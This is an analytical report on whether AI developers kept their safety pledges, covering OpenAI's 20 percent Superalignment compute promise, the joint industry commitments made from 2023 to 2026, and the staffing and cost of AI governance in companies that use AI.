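OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise in two ways. In the opening, OpenAI announces a new team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. OpenAI calls the Superalignment team its main bet in basic research but expects many other teams to contribute.

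The longer version is grammatically ambiguous, because "over the next four years" could describe when OpenAI would use the compute or when suppliers would deliver it. The South China Morning Post applied the four years to the compute OpenAI had secured, and its headline described the project as taking a fifth of the company's computing power.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, clarified some of this within weeks. He told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the total included everything OpenAI had access to and everything it had ordered. He also said the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. For example, his researchers might develop a method, and another team might use most of the compute to scale it up. He had been less definite with Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, where he first said the compute was for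 "this effort" and then corrected himself, saying it was for the effort of aligning superintelligence.

One of Wiblin's listeners had already raised the concern that a fifth of the compute secured so far could become a small share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which it would raise by much more than a factor of three. He was also fairly confident that he could get more compute if he had a good plan for using it.

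The research plan would have needed little compute at first and a lot later. OpenAI wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, test whether it could be trusted, and then run it at huge scale to work on the harder problem of superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that no existing method was really ready to run at scale. A low share in the first year would therefore not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

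### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's share stayed far below that level. Between reviews, researchers could request extra chips, which OpenAI called "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

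According to one source, OpenAI never set a clear method for calculating the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the computing power in the fourth year. The team published an experiment in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the same source said a shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

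Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's computing power depended partly on one executive's standing, which is an unreliable basis for four years of research. OpenAI may never have set the computing power aside at all if the other source is right.

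Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so members of the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". William Saunders, another former employee, said in written testimony to a Senate committee that September that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024). OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization instead of keeping them separate.

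In an April 2026 New Yorker article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its resources at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

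The 1 to 2 percent figure is one team's share of the whole company's compute. It can't be compared directly with the 20 percent pledge, which covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and allowed other teams to use some of that share. Figures OpenAI has since published allow a rough comparison. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) gives the company's computing capacity, measured by the power its chips draw, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 40 megawatts, while 1 to 2 percent of even the 2024 capacity would be only 6 to 12 megawatts. Counting the chips on order in July 2023 and allowing for the age of the team's chips would both widen the gap.

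Murati's reported reply to Leike is more damaging than the percentage. According to the same New Yorker passage, when Leike complained, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. An executive who thinks that is unlikely to be saving the compute for later, so the low share in the first year was probably not just a matter of timing. The promise was still useful to OpenAI. Leike told the New Yorker that creating the team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

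### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", and only for superintelligence alignment. The senators therefore described a larger promise than OpenAI had made, and one that more kinds of work could satisfy.

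Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the promise to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. He did not say how much of the computing power had been used so far or give a schedule. Altman restated the promise the next day in a post reproduced by NDTV, and he too left out that it was limited to computing power already secured.

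| Statement | 20 percent of what | For what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, opening (July 2023) | Compute secured to date | "This effort", with a new team | A four-year goal, but no period for the compute |
| OpenAI's announcement, main text (July 2023) | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams | Four years |
| Leike (August 2023) | Compute in hand or on order | Superintelligence alignment, not necessarily by his team | Not stated |
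| Kwon (July 2024) | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| Altman (August 2024) | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Critics accused OpenAI of rewriting its promise. The announcement had introduced the Superalignment team and the compute in the same sentence, and as far as the critics knew, everyone had understood the compute to be for that team. One critic later conceded that the full text promised compute for superintelligence alignment without reserving it for one team, but still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the promise by denying the team compute, or even a plan for when it would arrive. The literal text might not require OpenAI to provide any compute until 2027.

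The concession is correct, and Leike had said much the same in 2023. News reports still often describe the pledge as one to the team, as Tech Brew did in 2026. But the concession doesn't justify the other change in Kwon's version, from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. The 2023 announcement said the new team's work would add to existing work on current models, such as reducing misuse and bias. Leike also told Wiblin that stopping users from getting around ChatGPT's safeguards was separate from his team's aim. If OpenAI can count work on current models, it can reach 20 percent much more easily, partly with work it needed to do anyway to sell its products.

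OpenAI's defense would be convincing if other teams had used the missing compute to work on superintelligence alignment, but Kwon's answer didn't show that they had.

### What 20 percent could amount to

A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a developer's chips provide 100 units of compute in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, for a total of 4,000.

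| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of the four-year total | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first year's compute, spread evenly over four years | 20 | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent |
| The same 20 units every year | 80 | 2 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 20 units in the first year, then 60 a year because the second year's chips were already on order | 200 | 5 percent | 2.2 percent |
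| A fifth of all compute every year | 800 | 20 percent | 20 percent |

Many readers pictured the amount in the last row, which Altman's 2024 post also describes. It is 40 times the amount in the first row, although one could honestly call either "20 percent". On the second reading, the developer could start at 20 percent and end below 1 percent without ever cutting the safety researchers' compute.

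The growth in this example is realistic. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in each of the two years after 2023, reaching about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Friar. Epoch AI estimates fourfold yearly growth, which also allows for more efficient chips. At that rate, the shares in the first two rows of the table would fall to about 0.2 and 0.9 percent of the total.

Growth also means that keeping the narrowest version of the promise takes only a small share of a year's compute at the end. In the example, 20 units is less than three days of the developer's compute in the fourth year. For OpenAI, running a fifth of its 2023 capacity for a year would use about as much electricity as running all of its 2025 capacity for eight days. If OpenAI has moved 5 percent of its compute to safety, the low end of what Mark Chen described in 2026, that share would provide the same amount in about five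 months at the company's 2025 size. So OpenAI may already have kept the narrowest version, if the work counts as superintelligence alignment.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping its promise, because it doesn't appear to have published any account of its progress since Kwon's letter. The roughly 20 percent that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is the extra compute for monitoring models, not a share of the compute it had in 2023. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, mentions the competitive disadvantage of pausing training in September but gives no figures for the promise. OpenAI has until July 2027 to publish some.

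### What a checkable pledge would have to state

A pledge needs a total that outsiders can look up or at least estimate. "Compute secured to date" was a poor choice because OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much that was. Friar's figure of 0.2 gigawatts is for 2023, not for July, and may leave out the chips on order. The company should also state how it counts chips of different ages, because otherwise it could fill the quota with its oldest cluster. A pledge of a fixed amount is easier to plan for but matters less as the company grows, while a pledge of a share of all future compute could become enormously expensive.

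The period needs interim minimums as well as an end date. OpenAI already set its budgets quarterly, so it could have promised a minimum for each quarter. Without one, it could put off providing almost all of the compute until the fourth year, and nobody could show that it had broken its promise. A strict quarterly minimum might waste compute if researchers had no large experiments ready, so it would be sensible to let them carry some over to later quarters.

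The company could settle what counts toward the 20 percent by publishing a list of eligible projects, with a rule for work that also makes its models more capable. The list would at least have prevented the argument over whether "superintelligence alignment" includes the safety of ChatGPT.

The company also has to specify in its pledge who receives the compute and whether they can use it without further approval. OpenAI had publicly promised compute to Leike's team, but the team still had to ask for chips, and the people who could refuse were also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's research. If a company reserves compute for a team, it should say who takes over the allocation when the team closes. If several teams share the compute, the company should give a figure for each, because otherwise it can tell every team that the compute went to another.

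Finally, someone outside the company has to verify the result. OpenAI can track its compute in some detail. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes a chart showing that chips for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in one week of August 2026. OpenAI has also published data on perplexity, a measure of how well its models predict text, even though it calls the data competitively sensitive. The first assessments by its new outside evaluators focus on alignment and safeguards, according to thezvi, so checking the 2023 pledge would be an additional task.

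A developer could put all this in a few sentences. It could promise at least 5 percent of its total compute each quarter, counted in hours on a standard chip, to a published list of alignment projects. The head of alignment would assign the compute, and an outside auditor would report the result within 60 days. With the invented numbers above, the projects would get 200 units over four years, ten times as much as under the narrowest reading of OpenAI's 20 percent.

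## Joint pledges and whether resources followed

OpenAI made its 20 percent promise alone, but since 2023 AI companies have also made joint pledges, usually at a government's request. These pledges cover testing, security, research and staff. Their clauses on resources contain no amounts, so it's hard to say what level of spending would break them.

### What the companies promised

| Pledge | Who made it | Resources promised |
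|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, later 16 | Security for model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, "empowering trust and safety teams" |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments, for developers everywhere | Investment in security controls, research and ways to reduce risk |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | "Sufficient resources" for managing severe risks, investment in cybersecurity |
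| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies | Safety teams, research on the safety of frontier systems |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | An internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording of the 2023 commitments. Companies promised a program for catching disloyal insiders, "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". A company that guards its other secrets lightly therefore promised only light protection for its models. The companies also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research" and protecting privacy and children.

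The commitments were also narrower than they looked, because the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to "continually invest" in their ability to assess and reduce risks. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

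The promise of "sufficient resources" is somewhat specific, because the resources must be enough for listed tasks such as assessing a model before release and monitoring how close it is to a danger threshold. A developer with nobody to do these tasks is clearly in breach, but one with 10 people and one with 200 can both say they have enough. Signatories promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold sensitive commercial information if releasing it would do more harm than good. A company could easily claim that its safety budget falls under this exception.

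The G7 code has 11 actions. One calls on developers to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insider threats, and another to "prioritize investment in effective mitigation measures". Companies signed the American commitments but not the G7 code, so it's less clear which companies have promised what under the code.

The Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made their commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams or similar structures, test their models for weaknesses, and protect their data and infrastructure. A promise to have a team is easier to check than a promise of sufficient resources, but a company could meet it by assigning one person.

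The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. Under the text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), companies are to "empower" the internal team, the same verb the White House used in 2023.

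Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Companies can choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and the accord specifies no penalties, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*. The accord also leaves the testing method open, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore each hire an auditor and get very different amounts of scrutiny.

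### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them. They used only documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole group discussed any disagreements.

The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76 percent. Companies earned about half of all possible points, so two people awarding points randomly at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scores therefore depend a good deal on judgment, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to vague wording in the commitments.

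The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple had the lowest, at 13 percent, but it had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights. The three indicators were cybersecurity practices for the weights, an insider threat program, and limits on who can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three. The paper gives two average scores for security across all 16 companies, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets zero in the lower average and full marks in the higher one.

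These scores measure public disclosure. A company with an excellent insider threat program scored zero if it published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication, and companies have good reasons to keep their defenses secret from thieves. Anthropic got no point for restricting access because its policy described access controls without saying that they covered the model weights. A zero may also reflect a company's business model, since a developer that publishes its weights has less to protect.

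Other points were too easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way, and without those indicators it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 percent instead of 80. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for good steps even when their other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

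Only one indicator, "Empower trust and safety teams", came close to testing resources. To pass, a company had to name such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, both on the basis of their teams' authority rather than their money or staff. They built safety assessments into their preparations for launching a model and let the teams use a full range of tools against malicious users.

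Inflection's pass also shows the weakness of relying on documents, since a website can easily keep describing work after the people who did it have left. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the study's cutoff.

Twelve companies received the point for advancing safety research. The indicator didn't measure how much research they did, so a company with one small project could score the same as one with a hundred researchers. The scorers excluded Adobe's research on fairness because they didn't consider it safety research. Adobe might have received the point under Stanford HAI's broader definition of responsible AI.

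### What companies report to the G7

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting system for the G7 code since February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations took part in the first round.

The questionnaire asks companies how they advance research and investment in areas such as safety, security, fairness and interpretability, and whether they take part in joint research projects. It also asks how they protect their systems against physical and digital attacks, and whether and how they train relevant staff in their governance policies and risk management.

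Companies are not asked for a budget, a headcount or a number of training hours, so they can answer every question without giving any of these figures. The answers show which kinds of work a company says it does, but they are much less useful for comparing effort, because a company that trained 20 people for an hour could write much the same answer as one that trained 2,000 people for a week. The process also doesn't include an outside audit.

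The AI Safety Index has an indicator for G7 reporting, which gives companies some reason to take part. The incentive would be more useful if the questionnaire asked for last year's safety spending and total spending. Companies might refuse to answer, but even a refusal would be more informative than a page about their values.

### Weaker promises to pause

In Seoul, signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. This may be the most expensive promise a company can make, because a developer that kept it could lose months of sales and leave a large research staff idle.

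By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some said they would decide whether to stop based on what competitors did. Anthropic's February revision is the clearest case. OpenAI weakened its pledge but kept a clause in its Preparedness Framework about halting development at the critical level. Since April 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

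The companies argue that a pause by one developer would do little good if the others carried on. The argument is serious, but the Seoul commitment contains no exception for what competitors do. Companies had said that their approaches might evolve and promised to explain any changes publicly. That covers new tests or better thresholds, but making the decision to stop depend on rivals is a much bigger change and is hard to reconcile with the text.

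A conditional promise could still work if companies agreed on the condition, but the developers' calls for a joint pause in 2026 didn't include such an agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the pause would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals didn't define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide, and no developer offered to pause first.

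Dropping the promise to stop can also weaken the financial case for ordinary safety spending. Suppose stopping costs a developer $100 million a week, and spending another $150 million on safety staff and compute would shorten an expected stop by two weeks. A developer that has to stop until its safeguards are ready would save a net $50 million by spending the money. If it can continue because its rivals are continuing, that saving disappears, and the safety team has to justify the spending some other way.

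The frameworks became more detailed in other ways. All four developers and xAI published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The frameworks commonly lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

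OpenAI and Anthropic paused training later in 2026, after loosening their commitments, so the written promises predicted the pauses poorly. A binding promise would matter most during a longer pause that management wanted to end.

### From the text to the money

A company has to take several steps before a pledge changes anything, and the pledge can fail at any of them even if the earlier ones went well. For example, to keep the Seoul promise to invest in protection against insiders, a company has to put someone in charge of it, such as the head of security. That person needs a budget and has to spend it on staff or software. The staff then have to use the software on the systems that hold the model weights, and someone outside the company should check that it works.

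Responsibility for safety is already unclear at some developers. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of senior executives. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which had promised in Seoul two years earlier to provide sufficient resources. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, had still not published a safety framework. The institute also told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Both companies had promised to produce these frameworks, so they fell short even before any question of funding.

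| Pledge | Furthest step with public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Purchases: by the end of 2024, four companies had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and seven had included AI systems in existing bug bounties | Budgets, and outside checks on most of the work |
| G7 code | Use, but only in the companies' own descriptions | Budgets, and any check of the answers |
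| Seoul, 2024 | Owners and staff at the leading developers | Frameworks at some signatories, budgets at all of them |
| Chinese commitments, 2024 | The text, in DeepSeek's case | A published framework or governance structure at DeepSeek |
| White House accord, 2026 | Agreed dates, with some outside evaluators already at work | Budgets, the scope of the audits, published results |

Bug bounties provide the best evidence on whether resources followed the 2023 commitments, because the outsiders who are offered rewards know whether they were paid. Governments can likewise tell whether they have received promised access to models. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul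 Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The delay came to light because the institute could notice it. No one outside a company receives the "sufficient resources" it pledges, so a shortfall is harder to detect.

The 2026 accord is better than the earlier pledges in this respect, because officials and the companies have since agreed on dates. At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce controls on their models, all by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

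Outsiders could check most of this in January by asking who is on the team, who the auditor is, and whether the committee has met. It would be harder to find out whether the auditor had enough time and access to do a good job. An auditor with two staff and a set of policy documents would meet the deadline as well as one with 30 staff and access to training systems. The White House could fix a lot of this by asking each company to publish the auditor's fee, number of staff and level of access, which wouldn't reveal anything useful to a thief.

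Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state what would count as sufficient evidence, fit the companies that sign them, and come with public reports. They suggest a report six months after signing. The accord includes dates, but it doesn't state what evidence would be sufficient or require companies to publish their results. It also applies the same four layers to Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips, as to Anthropic.

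### Would they have spent the money anyway?

Even a fully documented budget wouldn't show that a pledge caused the spending. Suppose a company spends $30 million on audits and insider protection in the year after it signs. It had already planned to spend $20 million of that in the same year and another $6 million the year after. The pledge therefore brought forward $6 million and added $4 million, but the company could still truthfully report $30 million of spending under the pledge.

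Much of the work was probably already planned. Companies were already taking some of the steps in the 2026 accord or had previously promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Developers also have a commercial reason to protect their weights from competitors. In the study of the 2023 commitments, every company reported its models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and companies do have to tell potential customers what their products can do.

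The first seven companies to sign in 2023 scored an average of 69 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. A two-month head start is too short to explain much of that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were closer to how the first group already worked. That seems likely, because the White House invited the leading developers first and the commitments covered things they were already doing, such as testing models before release.

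It is harder to tell whether the pledge led to the industry's own safety forum. The 2023 commitments included a promise to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards, and four signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month. Four competitors are unlikely to have planned an organization together in a few days. The White House may have pushed them to do it, or they may have put an existing plan into the pledge. The AI Safety Fund, which followed in October, was more than the pledge required.

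The largest known shifts of resources came in 2026, and the companies attributed them to incidents and more capable models, not to joint pledges. Anthropic delayed its next model two months after signing the accord, but the accord did not require it to. Scripps News notes that Amodei called for stricter measures than the accord contains, including mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organizations.

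Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't show much about whether the pledges led to more spending. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, Alibaba and DeepSeek weren't among the original Seoul signatories, and their safety frameworks received a D− and an F. Mistral and Z.ai had signed, but their frameworks received an F and a D−. The better grades all went to companies that had other reasons to do well, such as large safety teams or customers who ask about risk. A fairer test would compare each company's spending before and after it signed, adjusted for the company's growth, but companies don't publish the figures needed. Anthropic has a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions, and Wang and colleagues recommend the format to other companies. Adding two years of spending to such a page would make the comparison possible.

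Pledges can also affect budgets indirectly. A safety researcher asking for staff has a stronger case if the chief executive has publicly promised "sufficient resources". California now legally requires large developers to have the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, so the voluntary text may have made the law easier to write. The accord mentions that its steps might become law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers are the only way to reduce the harm. He may be right about what would work best, but a voluntary audit can still find a problem that would be missed if companies waited for a law.

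The accord will probably increase safety resources most at companies that have done little so far. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November, so meeting the deadline for hiring an auditor may cost it little extra. Anthropic already has teams that check its controls. If xAI, now part of SpaceX, still had no meaningful safety team when it signed, forming one by December 31 would require new spending.

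## Governance staff and tools in companies that use AI

Most companies that use AI have never signed a public pledge about it. Many have an internal AI policy but too few people to carry it out. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ran a survey in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Only 10 of the 671 respondents thought their organization would need no more AI governance staff in the next year, yet just 8 percent said their organization was recruiting for the role. Companies can also give the work to existing employees, but this helps only if those employees have time for it.

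### From the inventory to an incident

A governance program begins with an inventory, a list of every AI system the company uses. For example, when an employer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants, the manager requesting it enters the supplier, the purpose, the data and the people it will affect. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), one of seven companies that IAPP describes in case studies, keeps all its internal and client AI projects in one inventory.

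Employees don't always report the tools they use. In a 2026 survey by DNSFilter, which sells software for blocking websites, 0.5 percent of respondents said that employees used more than 10 AI tools for work. But DNSFilter also examined two days of network traffic in August and found that 15.2 percent of organizations connected to more than 10 AI suppliers, according to Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026). Some of those connections may have come from AI features inside other software. The typical organization connected to five suppliers, in line with the three to five tools that most respondents reported, so the worst undercounting probably occurs at a minority of companies.

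Next, someone rates the system's risk. Software that drafts meeting notes might get a low rating. The applicant-ranking tool would get a high one, because the EU's AI Act treats AI for recruitment as high risk and a bad ranking can keep people from getting jobs. Companies can be stricter than the law. BCG, for example, includes uses that may involve children in its high-risk category.

A system rated high risk gets a fuller review before anyone uses it. At Mastercard, a core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects and calls in specialists for particular problems. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. For the hiring tool, reviewers might ask what data the supplier trained it on and whether a rejected applicant can appeal to a person.

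The company then tests the supplier's claims. Engineers could run old job applications through the tool and compare how it ranks men and women with similar qualifications. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS lets any employee join a "Purple Team" that looks for weaknesses in AI systems and proposes fixes. The company records the results, the conditions of use and who approved the system, so that later reviewers know what it accepted and why.

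The tool can get worse after launch if the supplier updates the model or the mix of applicants changes, so someone has to keep comparing its results with those from the original tests. If it began rejecting almost every applicant over 50, the company would need a person with the authority to switch it off that day, and others to find and reconsider the affected applicants.

| Step | Who does it | What governance tools can do |
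|---|---|---|
| List | The manager responsible for the system, with IT and purchasing | Search network traffic and sign-in records for unlisted systems |
| Rate | A governance analyst | Suggest a risk level from a questionnaire |
| Review | Privacy, legal and security staff, plus senior leaders for high risks | Send questions to reviewers and track approvals |
| Test | Data scientists and security testers | Run standard tests for errors, bias and weaknesses |
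| Document | The responsible manager, with compliance staff | Collect evidence and fill in templates |
| Monitor | The responsible manager and engineers | Flag unusual results and block forbidden uses |
| Handle incidents | Someone who can stop the system, with legal and security staff | Cut off access and record what happened |

In a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, the average company carried out four governance activities, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026). Only 17 percent of respondents chose the highest level of maturity, at which governance is part of how the company designs its AI projects.

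### What it takes to govern 100 systems

Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, and each needs 30 hours of governance staff time for a first review and 8 hours for each quarterly check. The first reviews take 3,000 hours, and a year of checks takes 3,200 (100 systems × 4 checks × 8 hours). The total of 6,200 hours equals about 3.6 full-time staff working 1,700 hours a year each.

Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a software vendor's summary of IAPP pay data, gives median pay of about $169,700 for people who handle both privacy and AI governance. That is roughly $100 an hour, so the 6,200 hours would cost about $620,000.

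Each system needs a first review only once, so if the company added no systems in the second year, the work would fall to 3,200 hours, or 1.9 staff. If it added 50 systems at the start of that year, the work would take 6,300 hours, slightly more than in the first year.

Sorting systems by risk greatly changes the total hours. Suppose 10 of the 100 systems are high risk and get an 80-hour first review and 20-hour quarterly checks. Another 30 get a 30-hour first review and an 8-hour check twice a year. The remaining 60 get a 4-hour first review and one 2-hour check. Separately, assume governance tools save a fifth of the time for first reviews and two-fifths for checks.

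| Approach | First reviews | Checks | Full-time staff | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every system treated alike | 3,000 hours | 3,200 hours | 3.6 | $620,000 |
| Treated alike, with automation | 2,400 hours | 1,920 hours | 2.5 | $430,000 |
| Three risk tiers | 1,940 hours | 1,400 hours | 2.0 | $330,000 |
| Three risk tiers, with automation | 1,552 hours | 840 hours | 1.4 | $240,000 |

With these numbers, tiers save more time than automation, even though each high-risk system gets 160 hours of attention in the first year instead of 62. But the saving depends on accurate ratings, and a manager who wants quick approval has a reason to rate a system as low risk. If 20 of the 60 low-risk systems belonged in the top tier, reviewing them properly would raise the total from 3,340 hours to 6,420, which is more than treating every system alike would take.

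The table leaves out software licenses and the time of staff outside the governance team. If each first review also took 20 hours from the people who wanted the system, that would add 2,000 hours, or more than one full-time job.

### What governance tools can and can't judge

Governance tools mostly automate record-keeping. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) describes a central inventory as the foundation. It also recommends features that map how systems use data, collect evidence for auditors, and enforce a company's rules while a system is running. People can't do this enforcement by hand for AI agents, which may take thousands of actions between quarterly checks.

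The market for AI governance tools is small, and estimates of it vary. In February 2026 Gartner forecast spending of $492 million on AI governance that year. In August Gartner (2026) put AI governance platforms at $275 million, within a $2.8 billion market for securing AI. The two forecasts may define governance differently, since the August one has a separate $433 million category for controlling how employees use AI. These estimates equal 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the $64 billion that Gartner (2026) expects companies and other users to spend on AI models and platforms in 2026. They exclude the salaries of governance staff, which may well be the larger cost.

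In OneTrust's survey, 98 percent of respondents planned to increase their budgets for governance technology in the next financial year. Only 5 percent said that coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of an AI system. Software is unlikely to fix that, because it can send a review to the legal department, but the company still has to decide whether legal or the product team has the final say.

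A third of OneTrust's respondents also said employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. A shortage of reviewers can therefore leave the inventory of AI tools incomplete, since people who expect a long wait are less likely to register what they use.

BCG compared the governance tools on the market, found none that met its needs, and built its own. It uses the system for client work and for every kind of digital risk, which justified the expense. A company with 100 AI systems would probably have to buy a tool instead. Gartner warns that a startup's product may change after a larger company acquires the startup.

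A governance tool can show that hiring software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but people have to decide how much of a difference is tolerable and whether the employer should rank people by software at all. The tool's results also depend on what employees enter. If a manager writes that a person will review every rejection, the automatic risk rating will probably be lower, even if nobody has time for those reviews.

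### Budgets, owners and obstacles

Most of the AI governance budgets in the IAPP's survey were far below the $620,000 in the example. Depending on which department led the work, between 48 and 71 percent of respondents reported less than $100,000. At $100 an hour, a budget of that size would buy fewer than 1,000 hours, enough to review about 33 systems once, with no follow-up checks.

In the same survey, 64 percent of respondents called their budget insufficient and 18 percent called it sufficient. Among those with budgets of $1 million to $4.9 million, 55 percent wanted more. A majority, 62 percent, thought they had enough only in the group with budgets above $5 million. People who run a program usually want a larger budget, so these answers don't establish how much a company needs.

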